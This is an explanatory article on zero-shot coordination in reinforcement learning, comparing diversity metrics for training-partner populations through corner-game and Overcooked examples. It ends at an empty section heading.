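# Partner diversity metrics and the partners an agent will actually meet

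## What is a diverse set of training partners for?

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an artificial agent that cooperates well with a partner it has never trained with. Research on ad hoc teamwork studies nearly the same problem, in which an agent joins unknown teammates and has to be useful without prior agreement about who does what. The partner may be a person or an agent from another developer. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of autonomous cars from several firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day and have had no chance to agree on how to handle them.

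An agent usually prepares to work with strangers by practising with simulated partners. The agent in preparation is the ego agent, the simulated partners are its training population, and the people or agents it will eventually work with are its deployment partners. Developers generally want a varied training population because of the problems that arise when an agent practises only with itself. Many of them measure the variety with a diversity metric, a number computed from the population. They hope that ego agents trained with higher-scoring populations work better with strangers.

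### Self-play and the corner game

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it has observed so far. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that earn reward. The return is the total reward over a game, usually with later rewards counting slightly less, and J(π, π′) is the expected return when policies π and π′ play together. In a fully cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, so J(π, π′) is the expected return for each of them.

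Self-play trains a policy by pairing it with itself, or with a partner that learns alongside it. It has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but it does badly at preparing agents for partners they haven't trained with. A small game in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) shows why. Two players move around a square grid, one step at a time. If they arrive together at any corner, both get a reward of 1. If they go to different corners, they get nothing.

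Suppose, for simplicity, that each player picks a corner at the start and walks there. An untrained policy and its copy each pick every corner with probability 1/4, so they meet a quarter of the time. More generally, if the policy picks the corners with probabilities a, b, c and d, its return with itself is a² + b² + c² + d². Now suppose that chance early in training shifts the probabilities to 0.28 for corner A and 0.24 for each of the others. The return rises to 0.2512, and A becomes the best corner to choose because the copy goes there most often. Training therefore raises the probability of A, which makes A better still, until the policy always goes to A and always scores 1.

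A second training run may tilt towards corner C and also end with a perfect score. The two trained agents score 0 when paired with each other. Across many independent runs, two agents will share a corner a quarter of the time, so their average return will be 0.25, the same as two untrained players would get.

A convention, such as "meet at A", is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it pays off only if both partners follow it. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) compare conventions to languages and define them formally. Their definition starts from the lower of the two returns that a pair of policies earn when each plays with itself. The pair's return together is at most a small margin ε below that figure if they share a convention, and at least a larger margin δ below it if they follow different ones. In the corner game, there are four conventions, ε can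 be 0 and δ is 1. They also warn that trained agents in richer games may not divide so cleanly into conventions. For example, one policy may work with a second, and the second with a third, while the first and third fail together.

The damage can be nearly as bad in a serious game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and share information through a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by one self-play method, varying the random seed and network design. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

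Chess programs avoid this problem because their games are competitive. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, point out that an opponent's unexpectedly poor move in a two-player zero-sum game can only raise the agent's score. When a teammate does something unexpected, both players may do worse.

### How to read a cross-play matrix

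The first Hanabi figure is a self-play return, the score of a policy with itself or with the partner it trained with. The second is a cross-play return, the score of policies that did not train together. A cross-play matrix shows the return for every pairing. The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the highest return with that partner. In the corner game, the best response to a player who always goes to B is to go to B at the same pace.

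Here is a matrix for a made-up training population of four partners, all starting from the centre of the grid. Each row is a partner, and each column is the best response to one of them.

| Partner | Response to 1 | Response to 2 | Response to 3 | Response to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: corner A, up then left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: corner A, left then up | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: corner B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
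| 4: corner C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play returns. A low number there would mean that even a teammate tailored to that partner does badly with it. Off the diagonal, a 0 means that the response to one partner is useless with another, and a 1 means that it works with both. Partners 1 and 2 walk different routes but call for the same response, so the difference between them is superficial. The twelve off-diagonal entries average 2/12, or about 0.17, so by that measure the population is fairly incompatible, which many designers would consider a strength. But no partner goes to corner D, and a reader couldn't tell from the sixteen numbers that this fourth corner exists.

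### Training in two stages

Most current methods give the ego agent many partners and proceed in two stages. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) describe one of the simplest versions, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. In the first stage, they train 32 agents by self-play that differ only in random seed, and keep three snapshots of each, taken before training, when the agent reaches half its final reward, and at the end of training. The different seeds are meant to produce different conventions, and the snapshots different levels of skill. In the second stage, they freeze all these partners and train one ego agent to earn the highest average return across the whole pool. If the partners kept learning, they would adapt to the ego agent, and the group would tend to drift towards a single way of playing.

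In the second stage, the ego agent should learn to adapt. With a pool that contains one partner for each corner, an agent that commits to a corner in advance scores 0.25 whichever one it picks, while an agent that watches its partner's first steps and follows can score close to 1. Sriraman and colleagues note that a generalist may still score lower with a given partner than a specialist would, because it has to spend part of the game finding out which partner it has.

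A varied pool also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to adapt. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signalling game in which one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and the other guesses the number or passes. There are 24 ways to match the signals one-to-one with the numbers, so the guesser has to work out its partner's code over sixteen rounds. As the pool of signallers grew, the single ego agent had more and more trouble doing this and settled into a fixed style of play. Some failures that look like the result of a badly chosen population may instead come from the second stage, when the agent trains with that population.

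Much of the evidence on partner diversity comes from Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks a reward of 20. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The five original kitchens pose different problems. In one the cooks collide easily, in another neither can finish a soup alone, and in a third passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them round. The cooks develop conventions about who fetches, who serves and who gives way.

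*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that have used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination. Overcooked is a two-player game with six actions, so results from it may not carry over to richer settings. Within the game, though, the kind of variety in the partner pool clearly matters. Strouse and colleagues tested their ego agents with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate human players. Agents trained with the full method made 10.6 deliveries per game. When the researchers kept all 32 partners but dropped the less skilled snapshots, deliveries fell to 4.7.

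### The goal and the metric

A formal statement of what the training population is supposed to achieve comes from Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*. Call the training population T, and let E be an evaluation set of partners whom the ego agent will meet later. In slightly simplified notation, the second stage of training produces

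ego(T) = the policy π with the highest average J(π, p) over partners p in T.

The robustness of that agent is its average return with the evaluation set:

M(T, E) = the average of J(ego(T), q) over partners q in E.

The aim is to choose the T for which M(T, E) is highest. The paper's one condition on E is that every partner in it is feasible, meaning that some policy can score above a threshold set by an expert when paired with that partner. The paper excludes infeasible partners on the grounds that they are rare in practice.

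If the developer knew E, the ideal solution would be to train on E itself. But the developer doesn't know E, so a diversity metric depends only on the training set, even though the quantity that matters, M, also depends on E.

The corner game shows why this is a problem. If the corners are lettered A to D clockwise from the top left, a half-turn of the grid turns a training population that goes to A and B into one that goes to C and D. Any metric that measures how much the partners differ, and has no built-in preference among corners, must therefore give both populations the same score. Yet if the deployment partners all head for A or B, the first population yields an ego agent that scores close to 1, while the second may yield one that scores 0 because it has learned only to choose between C and D. If the deployment partners prefer C and D, the result is reversed. A more sophisticated metric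 of the same kind would not help, because which population is better depends on E.

Training with partners bound for all four corners works in this game, which supports diversity as a goal because, with enough variety, the developer doesn't need to know which partners the agent will meet. An agent that has practised only with partners bound for A, B and C might also learn a general habit of following and cope with D. Rahman and colleagues (2022) allow for such generalisation but consider it less reliable than training with every kind of partner who needs a different response. In a kitchen, unlike on the grid, nobody has a complete list of conventions, and a population of 32 has to leave some out.

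To calculate M, researchers have to substitute something for E. The 2023 paper by Rahman and colleagues defines the goal as an average over evaluation sets drawn evenly from all possible policies. Its tests in the corner game use fifteen hand-written partners, including one that walks to the nearest corner, one that walks to the furthest, and several that favour a particular corner 55% of the time. Zhang and colleagues posit a distribution over the partners an agent may meet at deployment, then train on a population generated by self-play, which in effect replaces that distribution. Each of these choices makes an assumption, explicitly or not, about who the partners will be, and a robustness score means little until the reader knows which partners were substituted for E.

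### Three things called diversity

"Diversity" covers at least three properties of a training population: how well the partners represent those the agent will meet in deployment, how many different responses they require, and how differently they act. A population can have any one of these properties without the others.

M rewards representation, which may require very little variety. If everyone the ego agent will ever meet goes to corner D, a training population with a single member, who goes to D, prepares it perfectly. A population that covers A, B and C is more diverse by ordinary standards but may not prepare the agent at all. Real partners are seldom so uniform. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that 25 people playing Overcooked followed a mixture of conventions, so there was no single human way of playing to copy. Still, a varied population can miss people's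 habits altogether. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked with both onion and tomato soups on order. A person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup. The ego agent, trained with Fictitious Co-Play, ignores this and adds onions to the pot, which makes the soup worthless. Presumably few of the agent's training partners had insisted on making tomato soup.

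The number of responses that the partners require reflects what the ego agent has to learn. Partners who go to the four corners require four responses, even if no one at deployment ever goes to the fourth corner.

Partners can act differently without requiring different responses from the agent. For example, there are six shortest routes from the centre of a five-by-five grid to corner A. If six partners each take a different route, their behaviour is distinguishable, but the same well-timed walk to A is the right response to all of them. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about kitchens, where two cooks may take different paths while following the same strategy, such as carrying only onions.

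Differences in action are the easiest of the three to measure, because they can be read directly from recorded games, and many metrics use them. At least one experiment suggests that they can be a poor guide to how well the trained agent will do with unseen partners. Hedayatian and colleagues (in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of generating a population of Overcooked partners. The population that varied most in the subtasks its partners carried out produced the ego agent that did worst with unseen partners. That agent's normalised return was 0.24, against 0.38 to 0.51 for the other four. The same population also varied much less in skill than the others, so its range of behaviour may not explain the whole gap.

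## Do measures of behavioural difference pick out useful partners?

Measures of behavioural divergence capture how differently policies act, but not how a teammate ought to respond to them. A score of zero means that the partners would act identically in every situation, so an ego agent needs to learn only one response to all of them. A high score is harder to interpret, because it may come from superficial differences or, with one popular measure, from partners who act at random.

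### From single moves to whole games

The simplest measure is expected action variation, which McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They simulate games within a population to collect a sample of states, estimate each agent's action probabilities in those states, and compare the agents two at a time. For agents i and j in state s, the comparison is the total variation distance,

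TV(i, j, s) = ½ Σₐ |πᵢ(a|s) − πⱼ(a|s)|,

where πᵢ(a|s) is the probability that agent i takes action a. Expected action variation is the average over pairs and states. It is 0 if all the agents always act alike and 1 if no two of them ever share an action. For agents that never randomise, it is just the share of states in which two agents choose different moves.

Other measures come from information theory. The entropy of a policy,

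H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a),

says how unpredictable its next action is. With natural logarithms, it is 0 for a player who always heads for corner A, and log 4, or 1.39, for one who picks evenly among four corners. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of n policies with their average, π̄:

JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ πᵢ(a) log [πᵢ(a) / π̄(a)].

It is 0 when the policies are identical and reaches its maximum, log n, when no two of them ever choose the same action.

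In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021) apply this divergence to whole games. Their objective, TrajeDi, compares the probabilities that policies give to trajectories, the complete sequences of states and actions, because a partner's next move can depend on everything it has observed so far. They train the partners and the ego agent together, adding the weighted divergence to the agents' returns.

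TrajeDi has one more ingredient, called action discounting. For each step t of a trajectory τ, it defines

δᵢ,ₜ(τ) = the product, over all steps t′, of πᵢ(aₜ′|sₜ′) raised to the power γ^|t − t′|,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With δ̄ₜ for the average of this quantity over the n partners and T for the length of the game, the objective is

JSD_γ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ|πᵢ) × (1/T) Σₜ log [δᵢ,ₜ(τ) / δ̄ₜ(τ)].

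When γ is 1, every exponent is 1, and the formula becomes the ordinary divergence between trajectories. When γ is 0, only the action at step t counts. For values in between, more distant steps count for less. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a partner would make a move with probability 0.01. That move contributes a factor of 0.01 at the step where it occurs, but a factor of about 0.996 ten steps away, which is nearly the same as leaving it out.

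Lupu and colleagues included the discount because they foresaw that, in a game with many near-identical good policies, a population could reach the maximum divergence with trajectories that differ only trivially, such as by one action in a long sequence.

The researchers demonstrated the TrajeDi bonus in a one-step game where one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Rows 1 and 2 both give a reward of 1 with column 1. Each of the other eight rows gives 1 with a column of its own and at most 0.02 with any other. The researchers trained 50 populations of two partners, each with a common best response. When best responses from separate runs were paired, they received the full return if trained with the bonus, but did only slightly better than chance if trained without it.

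The bonus succeeded here by finding a superficial difference. Rows 1 and 2 are the only two rows that share a best response, so two partners who use different rows and share a best response must use those, and that response is column 1. This gives independently trained agents a solution to converge on, as Lupu and colleagues wanted, but an ego agent trained with these partners would not learn several responses.

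In Hanabi, the improvement was smaller because scores were already close to the maximum of 25. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *TrajeDi AAMAS poster*, started from agents trained with Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method, which pairs an agent with relabelled copies of itself. Best responses to pools of these agents averaged 23.66 in cross-play, and 24.09 when the pools were also trained with the TrajeDi bonus.

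### Population entropy and random partners

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses a different bonus. It first defines population diversity as the partners' average entropy plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the gap between two distributions, over all pairs of partners. This sum is awkward to train on because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population, and the divergence becomes infinite if one partner never takes an action that another sometimes takes. The paper therefore uses the entropy of the average policy, H(π̄), and proves that it never exceeds the original sum. In training, a partner that takes action a in state s receives the task reward minus α log π̄(a|s), where the weight α sets the size of the bonus. This gives partners a larger bonus for actions that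 the population as a whole rarely takes.

Population entropy has two parts, as a short derivation shows. Splitting the logarithm in the Jensen-Shannon formula gives

JSD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ πᵢ(a) log πᵢ(a) − (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ πᵢ(a) log π̄(a).

The first term is minus the partners' average entropy. In the second term, the average of πᵢ(a) over the partners is π̄(a) by definition, so that term, with its minus sign, equals H(π̄). Rearranging,

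H(π̄) = average of H(πᵢ) + JSD(π₁, …, πₙ).

Population entropy is therefore the randomness within partners plus the disagreement between them, and the same total can come from either. Here are three populations of four partners in the corner game, with the choice of corner treated as a single action.

| Population | Population entropy | Average entropy of a partner | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Self-play return |
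|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four always go to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One partner for each corner | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1 |
| All four pick a corner at random | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.25 |

The four random partners are identical, but they reach the maximum entropy. An ego agent can't learn anything about conventions from them, because it scores 0.25 whatever it does.

The task reward is supposed to rule out such populations, and in this example it does. The random partners and the four specialists receive the same bonus, but the specialists earn 1 in self-play and the random partners 0.25, so training should favour the specialists at any bonus weight α. The task reward is a weaker safeguard when there are fewer partners than conventions. With two partners who each commit to a different corner, the objective is 1 + 0.69α. If one partner chooses between A and B by coin toss and the other does the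 same between C and D, it is 0.5 + 1.39α. The coin-tossing pair scores higher once α exceeds about 0.72. In a kitchen, where a population of five can't represent every way of working, a large bonus may likewise produce partners who are partly erratic.

Zhao and colleagues' own measurements suggest that a population's entropy can rise because its partners act more randomly. They trained Overcooked populations with eight values of α, the weight on the entropy bonus, and recorded the entropy at the point of best reward. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, it rose from 0.988 with no bonus to 1.791 with α at 0.04. The largest possible value with Overcooked's six actions is log 6, or 1.792, so the average policy must have been almost uniform. If the population had five members, as in the researchers' video, disagreement between them could contribute at most log 5, or 1.609, and the rest must have come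 from randomness within the partners. In the video, one agent throws an onion into a random spot, and Zhao and colleagues describe the policies as more stochastic.

The weight can also be too small. With α at 0.005, entropy was lower than with no bonus in three of the five kitchens. A developer has to find a weight that increases variety without outweighing the task, and the entropy score doesn't show when variety has become noise.

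Still, a moderate entropy bonus can help. Teiletche and colleagues tested one in a rendezvous game much like the corner game. Its two players earn a reward of 2 if they meet at the same one of four landmarks. Populations of four self-play agents covered 2.8 landmarks on average, about what four independent random picks would cover, and in one run all four agents settled on the same landmark. Ego agents trained with these populations averaged 1.01 with scripted partners they hadn't met, while with the bonus they averaged 1.45.

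Scores with the bonus were similar to those without it in a predator-prey game (1.30 against 1.21) and lower in a foraging game (0.72 against 0.81) and in Overcooked (34 against 63), although the Overcooked runs varied so much that the drop may be noise. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the method that uses it also trains the agent more often with partners that are difficult for it.

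The failures in Overcooked are more informative than the averages. Partners trained by self-play mostly carried onions, so the ego agents learned to leave onions alone. When they met a partner who only plated and served soup, neither cook filled the pot, and the score was 0. With the entropy bonus, the score was 2. The bonus may have made the partners' individual moves more varied, but apparently too few partners left the onions to the ego agent. But Teiletche and colleagues used a weight of 0.005, which had little effect in Zhao and colleagues' kitchens, so they may have tested only a very weak bonus.

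### Rewarding partners for being recognisable

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, reward partners for being easy to tell apart. At the start of each game, the training partner receives a random number z from 1 to N, called its intent, and the ego agent doesn't see it. A classifier q attached to the ego agent tries to work out z from what the ego agent observes. Both players receive

R = task reward + λ log q(z|o),

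where o is the ego agent's observation, q(z|o) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true intent, and λ is a weight. To do well, the partner has to play the game successfully in N recognisable styles.

This reward is closely related to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the observations that the N styles produce. The average of log q(z|o) is at most this divergence minus log N, and it reaches that limit when the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. Since log N is fixed, training a partner to be recognisable amounts to increasing the divergence as estimated by the classifier. The method therefore avoids the problem of identical random partners, because no classifier can distinguish them. It can still reward superficial differences, since any visible habit can make a partner recognisable.

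In a small game that Lucas and Allen use to illustrate the method, the partner makes itself recognisable and does little else. Player 1 sees a cat or a dog and has four moves: leave, send a 0, send a 1, or give up 5 points to lift a curtain so that Player 2 can see the animal too. Player 2 then either leaves or guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong. In self-play, the two players settle on a code, such as 1 for cat, which fails with a new partner who uses the opposite code.

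Lucas and Allen gave Player 1 four intents and set λ high enough for recognition to take priority over the game. Player 1 then used its one move to announce its intent, so its messages carried no information about the animal. Player 2 learned to trust only the lifted curtain, which is the safe policy with a stranger, and ten independently trained agents were all compatible. With two, three, five or six intents, some pairings failed, so full compatibility depended on having exactly as many intents as moves. It also came from partners that varied only in the label they announced.

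A similar objective has worked in a much more complex setting. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) found that earlier methods failed to produce diverse coordination in a visually rich simulated task. The paper's method, which also rewards partners for being distinguishable, achieved 35% higher success than the baselines with new partners in unseen environments.

### Different routes and last moves

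A variant of the corner game shows how poorly these scores can reflect what an ego agent needs to learn. The grid is a corridor three squares wide and nineteen long, and both players start in the central square. Every corner is ten moves away, nine along the corridor and one to the side.

In one pair of partners, both go to the top right corner, but one steps up at once and then walks right along the wall, while the other walks right along the middle and steps up at the end. In a second pair, both walk right along the middle for nine moves, then one steps up to the top corner on the tenth move and the other steps down to the bottom corner.

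| | Same corner, different routes | Same route, different corners |
|---|---|---|
| Expected action variation | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| TrajeDi with γ = 0 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| TrajeDi with γ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves before a classifier can tell them apart | 1 | 10 |
| Return when the response to one meets the other | 1 | 0 |

The first row uses states from each partner's own games. The two route-takers would choose different moves in only one state in ten along the wall, but in nine in ten along the middle, because the first partner would step up at every square. Their average rate of disagreement is 0.5. The second pair disagree only at the end, in one state in ten, on either partner's path.

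Every measure that compares partners move by move rates the first pair as more different than the second, although one response suits both partners in the first pair and the second pair need two. Any-Play's classifier would also favour the first pair, because it could recognise them from the first move. The divergence between whole trajectories gives both pairs the maximum score of log 2, or 0.69, as it does for any two deterministic partners whose games differ somewhere. Since these four partners never randomise, the same holds for any discount γ above 0, and no setting puts the second pair ahead. Lupu and colleagues added the discount to play down a single differing action in a long sequence, but here that action decides whether the players meet.

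Larger populations have the same problem. The six partners who take different routes to corner A on the five-by-five grid have a trajectory divergence of log 6, or 1.79. Four partners who each go to a different corner have a divergence of log 4, or 1.39. A developer who chose the population with the higher score would prepare the ego agent for only one corner.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example of this problem in Overcooked. Two teams divide the cooking the same way and differ only in the paths their cooks take. A measure based on action distributions scores the two conventions as entirely different. But a new pair with one cook from each team earns the same high reward, because neither cook gets in the other's way. According to the paper, this happens because such measures do not use the task reward. It proposes checking whether partners can be swapped without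 lowering the reward. Rahman and colleagues have likewise compared TrajeDi and Any-Play with a measure built on best responses.

Whether a difference in route is superficial depends on the kitchen, though. In a narrow kitchen where the cooks collide easily, a partner who walks clockwise may need a teammate who also walks clockwise. A rule that ignored all differences in movement would be wrong there, and so would a rule that counted all of them.

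### When a random policy is the closer match

Researchers can also measure the divergence between training partners and evaluation partners. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CooT* for an agent that adapts to a new partner by reading a record of their recent games. They compared the actions that partners would choose in 10,000 random states from the Coordination Ring kitchen in Overcooked. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.3314 between the training and evaluation partners and 0.2976 between a random policy and the evaluation partners, so by this measure the training partners were further from the evaluation partners than the random policy was.

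Wang and colleagues conclude that the training and evaluation partners are distinct, so the agent couldn't have succeeded by memorising the partners it trained with. A second test, which paired partners from both groups with best responses trained for other partners, supports this more directly. Only the original pairs scored highly, so the evaluation partners seem to need responses that weren't in the training set.

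The two divergence figures could also mean that divergence doesn't measure relevance. If a smaller divergence meant better preparation, a developer should replace the trained partners with a random one. Few would, because a random partner seldom finishes a soup and follows no convention that an agent could learn.

A random policy can seem closer to an evaluation partner than a competent cook who works in another order, because it always gives some probability to the partner's move. Suppose the evaluation partner always makes one particular move in a given state. A policy that spreads its choices evenly over six actions has a divergence from it of 0.45, on a scale that runs up to 0.69. A training partner that also commits to one move has a divergence of 0 if the moves match and 0.69 if they don't. Averaged over many states, the committed partner is closer than the random policy only if its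 moves match more than about 35% of the time. The random states may also make the random policy seem closer, because some of them might never come up in ordinary play.

The training and evaluation partners were more alike than their moves suggest. Most of the training partners and all of the evaluation partners had learned under hidden rewards for events such as picking up onions or standing still. An agent that has practised with a cook who avoids dishes may be better prepared for another cook with a strong dislike, even if the two cooks choose different moves in most states. CooT averaged 47% of the best possible return with the evaluation partners in this kitchen. Wang and colleagues didn't include an agent trained with random partners, so we can't tell from their results how much the supposedly more distant partners helped.

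### Describing partners in words

If moves are the wrong thing to compare, one alternative is to compare what the moves amount to. PopGen, the system that Teiletche and colleagues built, begins with a language model that writes descriptions of possible partners, such as a cook who specialises in taking onions to the pot. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With each embedding eₖ scaled to length 1, the semantic diversity of K descriptions is

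D = the average, over all pairs k and l, of √(2(1 − eₖ · eₗ)).

Identical descriptions have a distance of 0. A language model then writes a program to follow each description, and another model checks sample games to judge whether the program does so. These programs are the training population.

A description of behaviour can omit the route, so a difference in paths need not raise the diversity score. The method's ego agents had the highest average return in all four games that Teiletche and colleagues tried. In Overcooked, they averaged 121 with unfamiliar scripted partners, compared with 86 for the runner-up, a method that rewards incompatibility, although the error bars overlapped.

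To test whether diversity was responsible, the researchers varied the number of distinct partners in Overcooked from one to eight. Every pool had eight members, so a pool with two distinct partners contained several copies of each. Semantic diversity rose from 0 with one distinct partner to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. The average return also rose, gaining 34% when the fourth partner was added and little after that. With one or two distinct partners, every ego agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst result improved sharply, and its highest average was 39.

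In the experiment, more kinds of partner made the agent more robust, but the diversity score rose with the number of distinct partners, so the result doesn't show that the score identifies a better population. The copies alone might explain most of the rise. If any two distinct descriptions were equally far apart, and the score covered the whole pool with its copies, it would depend only on the share of pairs that aren't duplicates. That share is 0% with one distinct partner, 57% with two, 86% with four and 100% with eight, so it rises quickly and then flattens, as the score does.

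A cleaner test would compare pools with equal numbers of distinct partners but different scores. Teiletche and colleagues generated suitable sets of 30 descriptions by several methods, with diversity ranging from 0.446 to 0.728. They compared the texts but didn't train ego agents on them.

Another problem is that the score applies to the partners' written descriptions rather than to their play. The programs followed their descriptions in only about two thirds of the sample games, so two partners with very different descriptions may behave alike if one of the programs is faulty.

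Even with a perfect program, someone would still have to choose how to describe the partners. "Walks up and then left to corner A" and "walks left and then up to corner A" are different descriptions of partners who need the same response. "Goes to the top right corner" and "goes to the bottom right corner" differ by one word, and an embedding may well place them close together, but no single destination works for both. Descriptions can therefore have the corridor problem too. They help when they capture the features a teammate has to respond to, and someone has to know or guess which features those are.

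In Overcooked, dividing cooks by role was a good guess partly because the test partners also differed by role. The four unfamiliar partners were a cook who only fills the pot, one who fills it and starts it, one who fetches a dish and serves, and one who waits for the soup and serves. The language models never saw these partners, but their descriptions of cooks such as onion specialists already divided cooks by role. A test with partners who differed in where they stood, or in whether they gave way, might have favoured other descriptions.

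PopGen also screens its descriptions by asking a language model whether a real player would plausibly play that way. This sensibly excludes nonsense, which can otherwise score very well on diversity, but it also assumes that deployment partners will play in ways the language model judges plausible. Teiletche and colleagues tested their agents only with scripted partners, and say that a study with people is still needed.

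## Is it better to count best responses than partners?

To find out which differences between partners a teammate has to respond to, a developer can train a best response to each partner and then try it with the others. If the response to one cook works just as well with a second, the ego agent needs only one response for both, however differently the two cooks move.

### When two partners need only one response

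In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman and colleagues use this idea to define a superficial difference. Writing BR(i) for the best response to partner i, two distinct partners i and j differ only superficially when

|J(i, BR(i)) − J(i, BR(j))| ≤ ε

for some small ε. In other words, partner i earns almost as much with the response made for j as with its own. (The formula printed in the paper has j itself where BR(j) stands here, but the surrounding text makes clear that the two partners must share a best response.) In the corridor, the players who take different routes to the same corner have a gap of 0, so they differ superficially. The players who part on the last move have a gap of 1.

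The argument against superficial differences is that training populations are small. Rahman and colleagues generate four to eight partners at a time, and two partners who share a best response fill two places but train the agent in only one response. Choosing partners at random can produce many such duplicates. In one of the paper's games, two players collect three objects together, which they can do in six different orders. If six partners each settled on an order at random, they would cover about four of the six orders on average, and all six only 1.5% of the time.

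A second training partner that calls for the same response can still be useful, because the ego agent also has to recognise its partner. Suppose one training partner reaches corner A, at the top left, by going up first, and another reaches corner D, at the bottom left, by going left first. A new partner who goes left first on the way to A will initially look like the one heading for D, and the ego agent may set off downwards. Practice with both routes to A could have prevented this mistake, even though both call for the same response.

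The definition also depends on which best response the developer has. One best response to a player who always goes to A is to walk straight there. Another is to set off for A but watch the player and change course if they head elsewhere. Both earn 1 with that player, but with a player who goes to B, the first earns 0 and the second can earn nearly 1. If the best responses were all of the second kind, the four corner specialists would barely differ. The definition therefore works as intended only when the best responses are themselves specialists. Training with a single partner tends to produce specialists, because the agent has no reason to learn to watch its partner.

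### BRDiv: scoring a matrix of returns

Two measures of best-response diversity have almost the same name. BRDiv, by Rahman and colleagues, uses returns, while BR-Div, from a different group, uses counts of events.

BRDiv starts from a cross-play matrix like the one for the corner game, with a row for each of K partners and a column for each best response. If Cᵢⱼ is the return of partner i with the response to partner j, then

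BRDiv = Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + Σ (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ),

where the last two sums run over all pairs with i ≠ j. The sum of the Cᵢᵢ is high when every partner plays well with its own response. The differences Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ are large when a partner does much worse with responses made for others, and the differences Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ are large when a response does much worse with partners it wasn't made for.

Both sums of differences subtract every off-diagonal entry once, so the formula simplifies to

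BRDiv = (2K − 1) × (sum of the diagonal) − 2 × (sum of the other entries).

Here are the scores for four populations in the corner game, assuming that every response walks straight to one corner.

| Population | Diagonal sum | Sum of other entries | BRDiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner for each corner | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| Two routes to A, one partner each for B and C | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| All four always go to A | 4 | 12 | 4 |
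| All four pick a corner at random | 1 | 3 | 1 |

BRDiv ranks the random partners last, although population entropy ranks them level with the four specialists. BRDiv also reverses the trajectory divergence ranking of the six partners who take different routes to A. They score 6, while the four specialists score 28. The highest possible score grows with the population, from 28 for four partners to 66 for six, so scores are comparable only between populations of equal size.

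To generate partners with a high score, Rahman and colleagues train two neural networks for each place in the population, one for the partner and one for its response. A shared network estimates the return of every pairing. The partners play some games with their own responses and others with other partners' responses, and each update changes the policies to raise BRDiv.

Training teaches the responses, as well as the partners, to do badly in mismatched pairs, so where several best responses are equally good, it favours the least adaptable. A low off-diagonal score may then reflect an inflexible response, when a more flexible one might have worked well with both partners. Rahman, Cui and Stone later proved that a population can maximise BRDiv and still leave out a convention.

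The relative weights of the diagonal and the other entries also matter. Under the original formula, a partner who earns the same return r with every response adds r to the score, so the formula never rewards doing equally badly with all of them. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for ten partners in which a partner's own response has a weight of 2 and each of the other nine has a weight of −0.5. The same partner then contributes 2r − 4.5r, or −2.5r. If the code sums the nine returns as the printed formula does, a partner who cooks equally well with every response scores lower than one who never cooks anything.

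### BR-Div: scoring counts of events

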